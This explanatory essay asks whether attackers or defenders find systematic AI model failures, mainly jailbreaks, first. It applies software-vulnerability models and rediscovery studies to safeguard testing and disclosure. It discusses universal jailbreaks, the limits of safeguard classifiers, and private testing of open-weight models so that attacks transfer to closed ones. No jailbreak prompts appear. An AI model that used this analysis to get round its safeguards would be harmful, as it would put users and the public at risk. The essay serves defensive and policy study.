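# Whether attackers or defenders find systematic AI model failures first

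## What it means to find a model failure first

A systematic failure of an AI model is an unwanted behaviour that a describable kind of input produces repeatedly, rather than a single odd answer that nobody can reproduce. Anyone who can send messages to a model can look for such failures. Attackers look for them in order to exploit them, and defenders look for them in order to get them fixed. The defender is usually the company that built the model (its developer), but outside researchers and government testers count too.

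How much harm a failure causes depends a lot on who finds it first. If the developer finds it before release, users may never encounter it. If an attacker finds it first, it stays open for as long as the attacker keeps quiet and nobody else discovers it, and in ordinary software that can be a long time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and the longest had lasted 30 months.

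In an invented example, a shop uses an AI model to handle refunds, which it allows within 30 days of purchase. On 20 May, a customer asks to return a kettle bought 45 days earlier, on 5 April, and writes the date as 05/04. The model reads this as 4 May, counts 16 days and approves the refund. The failure is systematic if the model misreads most dates that customers write day first, rather than only this one. A customer who notices the pattern can then get refunds on late returns until the shop notices it too.

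Nobody could have found this failure by reading code. A programmer can inspect the line of an ordinary refund program that interprets the date, but a language model has no such line, because it consists of billions of numerical weights set by training on text. Researchers do study what goes on inside models, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, monitors the internal activity of two of its GPT-5.6 models for signs that a harmful answer is coming. But nobody can yet work out from the weights which inputs will make a model go wrong, so people send it inputs and look at what comes back. Bulk querying means doing this with thousands to millions of inputs, from a script or a crowd, to find the ones that make the model fail. A crowd can do this without intending to. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) points out that many flaws come to light only once millions of people are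 using a model.

### Jailbreaks, and some terms from software security

Attackers and defenders both do much of their searching for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. Some are trivial. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it works under), and publishes those prompts itself. Other jailbreaks are serious enough that Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale for them.

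Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a safeguard classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests or answers. To be useful, a jailbreak has to get past all of the safeguards at once.

A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. OpenAI worries about these more than about one-off tricks. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker's effort would rise steeply if each exchange needed a new jailbreak. But testers set their own thresholds for "universal". FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). OpenAI's definition refers to many different requests but gives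 no percentage. Two testers could therefore correctly report different results for the same model, with one finding no universal jailbreak and the other finding one within hours.

The other terms come from software security. A zero-day is a software flaw that someone knows about but that has no available patch. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing it after an agreed delay, called the embargo. Software embargoes have traditionally lasted a few months, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). There is good reason for this secrecy, because in Bilge and Dumitraş's data the volume of attacks rose by as much as a hundred-thousandfold once the flaws became public. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report.

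### Four dates

"First" can refer to at least four events: the day someone first finds a failure, the day someone first reports it to whoever can fix it, the day someone first exploits it, and the day of the first fix. They need not come in that order, and different parties can win on different ones. Suppose the refund failure goes like this:

| Date | Event | Which "first" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | A researcher testing the model notices the misread dates | First found |
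| 10 June | A customer notices them independently and claims a refund the same day | First exploited |
| 12 June | The researcher finishes a write-up and sends it to the developer | First reported |
| 1 July | The developer changes the model | First fixed |

The defender found the failure a week before the attacker did, but the attacker still collected refunds for three weeks before the patch was released. Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation, so it is negative when exploitation comes first, and in this case it is minus 21.

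What the defender needs can be put as an inequality. Protection is complete only if

defender's discovery + time to report + time to fix < attacker's discovery + time to first use.

In the example, the left side is 3 June plus 9 days plus 19 days, or 1 July, and the right side is 10 June with nothing added. To beat the attacker, the researcher and the developer would have had to finish everything in under seven days. A defender with a slow reporting channel can lose this way repeatedly, even if they discover every failure first.

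*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traces flaws in Maven, a large repository of Java software. In 40 cases, programmers had written the fix before the flaw was officially public but released it only afterwards. When the release is late, projects that depend on the software have no fix to install for weeks to months. A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers has an advantage because a change reaches every user at once.

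That helps only if the developer acts on the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the developer of the Grok models, a universal jailbreak with screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. No date for a fix is known. When a developer does make a fix, outsiders cannot always tell how well it works. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, had developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

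### What each side has

The developer's main advantage is a head start, the time or access that a defender has before attackers can search the same system. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing organisations more than a month of access, starting on 3 June 2026. They could see things that no outside attacker sees, including the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifier's verdicts in real time. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU.

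After release, the developer also has logs of attackers who search for failures on its servers, and it can study those logs or ban the accounts. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for its model Claude Fable 5 for this purpose, although it admits that the policy hurts it somewhat with customers.

Attackers have fewer resources than defenders, but they need only one failure, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. The security engineer Ross Anderson once worked out how far that asymmetry can outweigh a difference in resources. An attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another, so the risk depends on the weakest capable model within reach, and models differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply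 a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one of them, and over 7 hours to develop a new one for the other. That is real progress by the better defender, but it doesn't make the weaker system any safer. UK AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take away most of the defender's advantages. The attacker runs the model on private hardware, where the developer cannot log activity, ban users or patch the model. What attackers learn this way may also help them attack other models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, discusses jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. If this is common, logs are less useful than they appear, because an attacker can make the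 failed attempts in private and try only jailbreaks that already work on an open-weight model against the real target.

### Finds that nobody records

Public records undercount the failures that attackers find, and careful counting can't fix this. Defenders have reasons to announce what they find, such as credit, a bounty or a publication, while attackers have strong reasons to keep quiet. *PACE* (2013), a paper on spotting security flaws in online text, notes that if the finder of a software flaw discloses nothing, the vendor and the public learn of it only when someone uses it in an attack or another researcher finds it independently. An attack reveals the flaw only if somebody notices it. A record with no attackers in it is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

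People have recorded software flaws for decades, but the dates in those records are still poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected 3,758 flaws for which there is evidence of exploitation. They could date a patch for 15.7% of them and the report to the vendor for none. Of the exploitation dates, 1,041 fall on days when a catalogue listed or imported a batch of flaws. These dates show when the catalogue added the flaws, which was after exploitation began, often by years. In a first round of measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates on which someone had published exploit code, because one data collector had mixed up the two.

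For AI models, the count of defenders' finds is also incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks under confidentiality agreements, and finds reported through them may never become public. It is hard to say how this gap compares in size with the one in attackers' finds. Developers at least know what has been reported to them, whereas nobody can count the discoveries attackers keep private. Controlled experiments avoid some of this problem because researchers playing the attacker can record when they succeed and what resources they used.

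### How model failures differ from software flaws

So far software has served as the comparison, and it is a good one up to a point. It strains in three places.

A model failure may occur only some of the time. Most software flaws respond to the same input in the same way, but a language model usually picks its words with an element of chance, so one query can produce a refusal now and a dangerous answer a minute later. UK AISI repeats each task ten times as a rule. The chance that one given query produces the unwanted behaviour on a single try is its elicitation probability. If that is one in a thousand, a tester who tries the query 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while an attacker who tries it 10,000 times is almost certain to see the failure. Developers accordingly report rates. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the newer model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a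 set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and it still leaves about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. (The figure covers many different requests, so it does not reveal whether a few of them always get through or most of them occasionally do.)

A fix may also cover only part of the failure. The shop might teach its model that 05/04 means 5 April and find that it still misreads 05.04. Similarly, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific ones it had heard about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Old failures can also come back, which is presumably why OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra again on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Software fixes can be incomplete too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers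 or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI models repair software flaws and then kept attacking the repaired programs. After the repair had stopped the original exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. This percentage is rough because the intervals were not independent. Models and software differ in degree here, since a programmer can at least look at the faulty line and reason about what else it affects.

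Finally, one failure may affect several developers' models. Software products share flaws when they share code, but models can share failures without any common code because their developers use similar data and training methods, or train one model on another's answers (distillation). *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this, which is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. With 20 models and a target of 85%, the score is 0.05 if a single attack breaks 17 of them and 0.85 if each of the 17 requires a different attack. In one experiment, the researchers trained 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits on the labels of a single teacher model. The number of distinct attacks needed to reach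 85% fell substantially, although each classifier on its own was about as easy to break as before. Language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude model also scored lower as a group than the models they started from. The attacks in these tests had full access to the models' internals, which outsiders do not have with a closed model, so the scores do not predict what an ordinary attacker could do.

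If failures do spread in this way, each affected model has its own set of four dates. A second shop may run another developer's model that was trained partly on the first model's answers and picked up the same trouble with dates. The fix of 1 July does not correct that model, and unless somebody passes the report on, the customer with the old kettles can do the same thing at the second shop.

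## Ross Anderson's calculation: why a small attacker can beat a large defender

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines two people looking for flaws in a program the size of Windows 2000. The program has a million flaws, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and gets the results of 10 million hours of testing a year. He has to learn of each flaw before Paddy does.

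With a million flaws that each take a billion hours to find, a tester finds one flaw every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But in 10 million hours of testing, Brian would find only 10,000 flaws, or 1% of the million. (Anderson's figures would be right for 100 million hours.) Correcting the error strengthens Anderson's argument, because at 1% a year Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding the flaw that Paddy found in the first year, and Paddy finds another one every year. Anderson also expects that Brian would send Microsoft so many reports that it would start ignoring him.

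### The general formula

Suppose that a system has N flaws and that a searcher comes across any given one at a rate of r per hour. The chance of still having missed it after t hours is exp(−rt). If the attacker has searched for a hours and the defender for d hours, the attacker alone knows a given flaw with probability

q = (1 − exp(−ra)) × exp(−rd).

The first factor is the chance that the attacker has found it, and the second is the chance that the defender hasn't. The attacker then holds at least one private flaw with probability

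1 − (1 − q)^N.

This assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, that both sides search at random and independently, and that the defender immediately fixes whatever turns up. With Paddy's 1,000 hours and Brian's 10 million, it gives:

| Number of flaws | Hours to find a given flaw | Paddy's chance with no defender | Paddy's chance against Brian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 63.2% | 62.8% |
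| 1,000 | 1 million | 63.2% | 45 in a million |
| 100 | 1 million | 9.5% | 5 in a million |

In the million-flaw system, q is just under one in a million, so the combined chance across all the flaws is about 63%. Brian's 10 million hours make almost no difference. In the 100-flaw system, he finds each flaw ten times on average, so his chance of missing a given one is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

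Whether Paddy or Brian succeeds depends on both the number of flaws and how hard each one is to find. A tester finds a flaw every 1,000 hours in both the 1,000-flaw system and the million-flaw system, so the two would look equally bad in a short test. But Paddy's success depends on how often any flaw turns up (N times r), while Brian's depends on how often each particular flaw does (r alone). To reduce Paddy's chance to 5%, Brian would need about 3 billion hours of testing in the million-flaw system but only 3 million in the 1,000-flaw one.

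Anderson considered three things that could help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the flaws matter for security, but Paddy can compensate by recruiting 100 volunteers or trading flaws on a grey market. Second, one fix may remove many flaws at once. If half of the serious flaws were stack overflows (a common type of memory error), a new compiler might remove them. Third, designers could make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find every flaw in it, but Anderson thought this unlikely because it would make applications harder to write. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the new compiler is probably the safeguard classifier, since it can block many jailbreaks that nobody has found.

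For an AI model, counting queries is more natural than counting hours. The rate r is then the chance that a searcher tries the right kind of input, multiplied by the elicitation probability. Nobody knows N or r for a real model, although Anthropic has tried to forecast rare failures from small tests. There are rough methods for estimating how many errors remain in software. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his textbook, Anderson describes planting 100 errors in a program. If a tester finds 70 of them and another 70 that nobody planted, about 30 unknown errors should remain. He warns that the real number is almost always higher, because the estimate assumes that the unknown errors resemble the known ones.

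### Relaxing the assumptions

Real flaws vary enormously in how hard they are to find. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), used methods from thermodynamics to calculate how often a large program fails as testers find and remove its flaws. Testers tend to find the easy flaws first, and after t tests the program still fails at a rate of about k/t, where k depends on the initial quality of the code and the scope of the testing. This result assumes that repairs introduce no new flaws, and it holds only while the number of tests is well above the number of flaws and well below the number of possible inputs. The k/t rate roughly fits older measurements of commercial software.

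Adding up q over the mix of difficulties they derived gives the attacker an average of k × ln(1 + a/d) private flaws. Paddy has one ten-thousandth of Brian's hours, so he can expect one private flaw if k is about 10,000. That would be a very bad program, in which Brian would find nearly 7,000 new flaws every time he doubled his total testing, but Paddy can still win. Paddy is most likely to find a flaw that Brian has missed if it is one Brian would expect to find about once in all his testing, because Brian has probably fixed the much easier ones and Paddy is unlikely to find the much harder ones.

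The two sides may also search in the same places. Brady and colleagues show that, in a uniform program, running all the tests on only 1/K of the code has the same effect on that part as running K times as many tests on the whole program. If Paddy and Brian both work on the same hundredth of the million-flaw program, Paddy's chance drops from 63% to 31%. If they share the same thousandth, it drops to 45 in a million. But if Brian works on a different part, he does nothing to hinder Paddy, whose chance is again 63%.

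So overlap helps a defender whose testers search the way attackers do, but testers often don't. Brady and colleagues report that when one tester passes a program on to another, the second often finds important bugs quite quickly. Anderson adds in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at spotting flaws than the outsiders who attack the product once it is on sale. In the early 1990s, for example, students in Germany lost legal access to *Star Trek* when Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried it, and they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. Researchers have measured how often two parties find the same software flaw, and those rates are a better guide than any assumption about overlap.

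To account for a defender's head start, the calculation has to include every flaw that Paddy finds before Brian does. The formula counts only the flaws that Paddy still has to himself at the end of the year, so it misses one that he finds in March and uses until Brian finds it in May. If both search steadily all year, Paddy is first to about one in 10,000 of the flaws that anyone finds. In the 100-flaw system, this gives him a 1% chance of being first to at least one, compared with a 5 in a million chance of still having one to himself at the end of the year. A one-month head start for Brian cuts the 1% to about 0.4%, and a full year cuts it to less than one in a million. In the million-flaw system, a full year's head start lowers Paddy's chance only from 63.0% to 62.7%.

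Better access to a system has the same effect as more hours spent testing it. Anderson cites an estimate that flaws in mature software are three to five times harder to find without the source code. Even if each of Brian's hours counted for five, Paddy would still have a 61% chance in the million-flaw system. A developer that can see inside its own model therefore gains a lot if the model has a modest number of findable failures, but very little if it has a vast number of rare ones.

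Imperfect fixes matter most in systems that Brian would otherwise defend well. Suppose 85% of his fixes work, which Brady and colleagues mention as one correction others have proposed. If he finds the flaws he failed to fix again and retries, Paddy's chance in the 100-flaw system rises from 5 to 20 in a million. If he never rechecks them, about 15 flaws stay open and Paddy's chance is 1.5%. Delay has a similar effect. According to Anderson, IBM once fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. If Brian waited until he had found a flaw eight times before fixing it, Paddy's chance would be about 2%, even though Brian finds each flaw ten times on average.

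Some people on the defender's side may also keep quiet about flaws they find. Anderson imagines the head of a US intelligence agency whose staff have discovered a way into Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would allow operations against 500 million people in Europe and Japan. If the agency keeps it secret, the hours its staff spent testing should count toward a rather than d.

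Eric Rescorla, whose work Anderson discusses, took the argument further, suggesting that disclosing and fixing flaws could do more harm than good if they are numerous and unrelated. Fixing one flaw would then hardly make the patched software safer, while publishing the fix would make every unpatched copy trivial to attack. This is a serious worry for open-weight models, because old copies stay in circulation, but less of one for a model that only its developer runs.

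### What it costs to find something new

Anderson picked his billion hours for illustration. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the effort needed for discovery grows in practice. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs and watching for crashes, much like bulk querying. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

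They found that each additional flaw requires multiplying the number of machines. If doubling the machines finds one more flaw in a day, finding another takes another doubling. Refinding known flaws faster requires far fewer extra machines, since twice the machines find the same set in half the time. By their calculation, 512 machines could reproduce in under a minute the crashes that one machine took almost six hours to find. An attacker with the same tool can therefore quickly find the flaws a defender has already found, which puts a defender who is slow to fix them at risk.

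Böhme and Falk use a hypothetical example to show how many more machines it takes to find each new batch of flaws. Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five more and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Brady and colleagues had derived the same logarithmic pattern two decades earlier; in this example, k is only about 1.1. An attacker with one ten-thousandth of Google's machines, which is Paddy's share, could expect to find about 0.0001 new flaws. Google therefore has the advantage here, although Paddy would have it in a program with an enormous supply of flaws.

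The evidence for this is good but narrower than one would expect from the number of programs. Böhme and Falk simulated the larger fleets by dividing the recorded times, which assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead. They counted actual vulnerabilities in only one set of 25 programs, and elsewhere mostly measured how much code the fuzzer reached. Their explanation also requires a few very easy flaws and a long tail of rare ones. The exponential cost disappears if only one flaw is left or all flaws are equally easy to find.

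Above all, both sides have to be using the same fuzzer. Security researchers responding to the results pointed out that better methods of generating inputs can reduce the resources needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude. An attacker who invents a better method doesn't have to repeat the defender's search. For AI models, this means that a developer's huge automated search protects well against people running a smaller version of the same search, but possibly little against someone with a new method.

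### When both sides invest more

Cheaper and better tools let attackers and defenders search more at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains when this happens. They measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends A and the defender D, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

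A × (N − D) / N,

until one side has found all N. Take a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. When each side finds one flaw, the attacker has 0.9 private flaws on average. When each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. At nine each the number is back to 0.9, and at ten each it is zero. Extra effort first helps the attacker, because the two sides seldom find the same things, and later helps the defender, because there is little left that the defender has missed.

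Garfinkel and Dafoe prove this for a simplified contest in which the two sides find flaws independently, no new flaws appear, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. They report that the pattern survives when they allow for correlated discoveries and diminishing returns. Their result doesn't show how close any real system is to the turning point, which can be a long way off. If Paddy and Brian both had 100 times as many hours in the million-flaw system, Paddy would end the year with about 37 private flaws instead of one. His total would fall back to one only when both had about 650 times their original hours.

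The shift in the defender's favour also depends on flaws running out. They don't run out under the mix of difficulties that Brady and colleagues derived. There, only the ratio of a to d matters, so increasing both by the same factor doesn't help the defender. That could continue until testers had tried a large share of all possible inputs, which nobody can do with a language model. New flaws can also delay the shift. Anderson expects that software makers may add code about as fast as testing improves it, and a developer that replaces its model with a newly trained one may have to repeat much of the search.

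Automation has a second effect, which may favour defenders sooner. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people using their own methods do, and greater overlap helps the defender. They therefore consider the short-run effect of automated search ambiguous, and suggest settling the question with data on how often different tools find the same flaws.

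## Stockpiled software flaws: how often two parties find the same one

Fixing a flaw hurts an attacker only if they already had that flaw or would have found it later. Security researchers measure how often this happens with the rediscovery rate, or collision rate, which is the share of one party's flaws that another party finds independently within a given time.

The share of flaws that both parties find depends on whose list it is measured against. Suppose an attacker holds 10 flaws, a defender fixes 1,000, and five flaws are on both lists. The defender has removed half of the attacker's stock, but only 0.5% of the defender's fixes were for flaws the attacker held.

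### Whether it pays to look

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked what happens if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody. If no attacker ever finds it, it does no harm, whereas publishing a fix exposes every unpatched copy to attack. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher stays silent and attackers do find the flaw, they first exploit it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, and the public attacks follow once the secret is out. With a probability p that attackers rediscover the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected harm only if

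p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

This condition is demanding, since p has to exceed 50% if the secret attacks do as much damage as the public ones, and 91% if they do a tenth as much.

Rescorla then tried to estimate p from the ICAT database of the US standards agency NIST. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, new finds should become rarer as the program ages. He saw hardly any sign of this. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in new finds, and even the most favourable reading of the data gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years. If the supply is practically endless and people find flaws in random order, two people will almost never find the same one, so p is close to zero.

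Rescorla also considered the opposite case, in which attackers eventually find every flaw, so reporting one only brings the harm forward. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the postponed harm counts for 89% of the same harm today, so secret exploitation would have to add at least 12% to the damage before reporting was the better choice. Rescorla doubted it would add that much, partly because of a claim that secret flaws leak after about a month on average. That claim now looks too optimistic, given the 312-day average in Bilge and Dumitraş's data.

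When only the developer runs an AI model, C_pub is close to zero once the developer has made the change. Almost any chance of rediscovery therefore justifies a private report, unless the details get out and the same jailbreak works on other models.

The weak point in Rescorla's argument is its assumption that people find flaws in random order. On a cryptography mailing list that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

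A year later, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) measured how often people independently found the same flaw, using Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. The bulletins name the people who reported each flaw. When they named several, Ozment checked, from published write-ups and by email, whether those people had worked separately. Of 182 flaws with a named reporter, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. One flaw was reported to Microsoft on 6 May 2004, again on 20 June and a third time on 7 July, six days before the patch.

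The true rate was probably higher. Nobody reports a flaw that is already public, so Ozment could see a second find only while Microsoft was still working on the patch, usually for less than three months. Microsoft may also have left some second finders out. (There is a possible error in the other direction, because Microsoft may have merged two similar flaws into one entry.)

Ozment had good explanations for the overlap. People use the same tools. In 2026, for example, people using AI models reported duplicate flaws to the Linux kernel. The part of a program that matters for security may also be small. When someone discovers a new kind of flaw or a new place to look, others rush to follow. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries alone.

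This evidence refutes the claim that p is negligible, but not Rescorla's conclusion. With p at 7.7%, secret attacks would have to do 12 times as much damage as public ones for reporting to be worthwhile. The inequality requires the chance that attackers find the flaw at any time while people still use the software, and a count covering a few months can only give a minimum for that chance.

### What outsiders found in a private stockpile

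Arnold Reinhold, another member of the mailing list, had suggested to Rescorla that governments and organised criminals were probably stockpiling flaws for later use. Thirteen years later, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied such a stockpile. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analyses 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A private group, which RAND code-named BUSBY, had collected them since 2002 and withheld another 20 to 30 as too sensitive. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products.

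By March 2016, other people had found and published the flaws behind 75 of the 207 exploits, or 36%. The commonly cited figure of 40% also counts eight that BUSBY itself disclosed. Another 79 were still secret, including 13 in software that was no longer maintained. Programmers had removed 21 by accident while rewriting code, and the status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

The share was much lower over shorter periods. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into intervals and removed the dead exploits at the end of each one, as the owner of a stockpile would. Outsiders found 5.76% of the stock in the median year and 0.87% in the median 90-day period.

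The exploits had an average life of 6.9 years before someone else published the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. BUSBY needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so about three weeks of work usually produced an exploit that lasted for years. This is bad news for defenders trying to find failures first, because everyone hunting for flaws in public, including the software companies themselves, removed about one-seventeenth of this group's stock in a typical year.

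Ablon and Bogart also looked for signs of which flaws would stay secret. They compared types of flaw, operating systems, and open- and closed-source software, and found no statistically significant difference in lifetime. The test was weak because only 127 exploits had the necessary dates. Still, anyone deciding which flaws are safe to keep secret and which to report has little evidence to guide them.

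In a 2017 critique on Flashpoint's site, Risk Based Security, a company that catalogues software flaws, complained mainly that RAND's dataset is secret, so nobody outside RAND can check the figures. The company also pointed out that RAND probably did not know when the second finder discovered each flaw, only when it became public. Both objections are fair. The company's third objection, that the range from under 1% to 40% is a reason to doubt the result, is weaker because any chance of discovery grows with the time allowed for it. Ablon and Bogart had already made this point, warning that people who argue for a high or low rate seldom name the interval.

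### Bug reports that arrive twice

In July 2017, a few months after the RAND report, Herr, Schneier and Morris reported a much higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They studied more than 4,300 serious flaws from the public bug trackers of the Firefox and Chrome browsers and of OpenSSL, an encryption library, and from Google's records for the Android operating system. They found that between 15% and 20% of these flaws had at least two independent finders within a year.

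The Chrome figures turned out to contain a mistake. Herr and colleagues had relied on a label in the database that marks a report as a duplicate. Many of those duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system, which had reported the same flaw more than once, and others came from one person reporting twice. For the revised version of 27 October 2017, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted a flaw only if two different parties had reported it. They also limited the Chrome sample to versions that Google had released to the general public. The revised data look like this:

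| Software | Years | Serious flaws | With two or more finders | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues describe the new results as largely in line with the old ones. That is true of the general conclusion, but the estimates changed more along the way than the two versions show. Slides for the Black Hat security conference, where Ablon and Herr shared a panel between the two versions, gave a rate of only 6.2% for Chrome, from almost the same number of flaws as in October. So the Chrome rate rose by about three-quarters when the researchers changed how they selected and counted the reports. Because Chrome supplies two-thirds of the records, its rate strongly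 affects the overall rate.

The OpenSSL rate is almost certainly too low, because OpenSSL's records can leave out a second discoverer. Its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other in 2014, but the records credit only the Google researcher. Heartbleed also shows why random order is a poor assumption, since two finds so close together after years of none would be very unlikely if people were searching at random.

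More than 60% of the repeat finds in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. But Herr and colleagues, like Ozment, could observe second finds only until the patch came out, so a flaw that Google fixed in three weeks could not produce a duplicate in week ten. The figure therefore doesn't show that a flaw is fairly unlikely to be found again after its first month.

The study's best-known critic was Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity. CyberScoop's *Study: Zero-days rediscovered much faster* (2017) reported his argument that many of the flaws in the data appeared to come from fuzzing, which he considered a fairly basic technique, and that bounty hunters don't find the same flaws an adversary would. Herr and colleagues replied to the first point in October that attackers can run fuzzers too, so a flaw found by both Google's fuzzer and an outsider is the kind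 of overlap they want to count. Their reply seems right for criminals with ordinary tools, but it does less to answer the second point, because the study has no data on how skilled the finders were or whether anyone could have built a working exploit from a given flaw.

The rate also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. If the flaws that intelligence agencies want are harder to find than even the most severe ones reported for bounties, an even smaller share of them should have more than one finder.

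### Why the 2017 rates differ

The two groups studied different flaws. BUSBY kept only flaws it could turn into reliable exploits, while the bug trackers include every serious flaw reported. Exploit developers also have a reason to avoid code that others are searching. Ablon and Bogart advise them to search the most complex parts of a program, which one researcher called "the most annoying".

The studies also dated second finds differently. Herr and colleagues counted a second find on the day the second report arrived, while Ablon and Bogart, at RAND, counted it when the flaw became public, so the second finder had to discover it, report it and often wait for a patch. That delay makes a large difference over 90 days. In Ozment's list of 14 Microsoft flaws, the median time from the first report to the patch was about 110 days. Much of the gap between RAND's 0.87% and the 20.2% that Herr and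 colleagues found for Android after three months must come from this difference in dating.

RAND's headline figures are hard to reconcile. If outsiders found a steady 5.76% of the flaws each year, the average life would be about 17 years, but RAND's estimate is 6.9 years. With the constant risk that Ablon and Bogart assumed in calculating it, an average life of 6.9 years implies that outsiders find about 13.5% a year (11% to 17%, given the margin of error on the average life). This is close to the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*.

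Part of the explanation is that the two RAND figures cover different exploits. The estimate of average life uses only exploits that were still secret in maintained software or that others had found. The yearly figure's denominator also includes exploits that programmers removed by accident and exploits of uncertain status. The yearly figure is also a median of rates that varied a lot from year to year, so it gives little weight to the bad years. This lower figure is therefore suited to estimating how much of a whole collection will be lost to outsiders in an ordinary year. The 13.5% figure is probably the better guide to how long a particular flaw will stay secret while the software is in use.

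That removes much of the apparent conflict, but the two groups counted so differently that the agreement may be partly luck. Neither dataset includes attackers who found a flaw second and kept it secret, so both rates are too low in that respect.

### Many flaws, or flaws that are hard to find

A low rediscovery rate can mean that a program has so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one, or that it has few flaws and each is very hard to find. In terms of Anderson's calculation, the rate gives some information about r, the chance of finding a particular flaw, and almost none about N, the number of flaws.

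Suppose one program has 1,000 flaws and another has 10, and an attacker has a 6% chance of finding any given flaw in either program within a year.

| Flaws that defenders find and fix | Attacker's chance of finding at least one, of 1,000 | Attacker's chance of finding at least one, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 100% | 46% |
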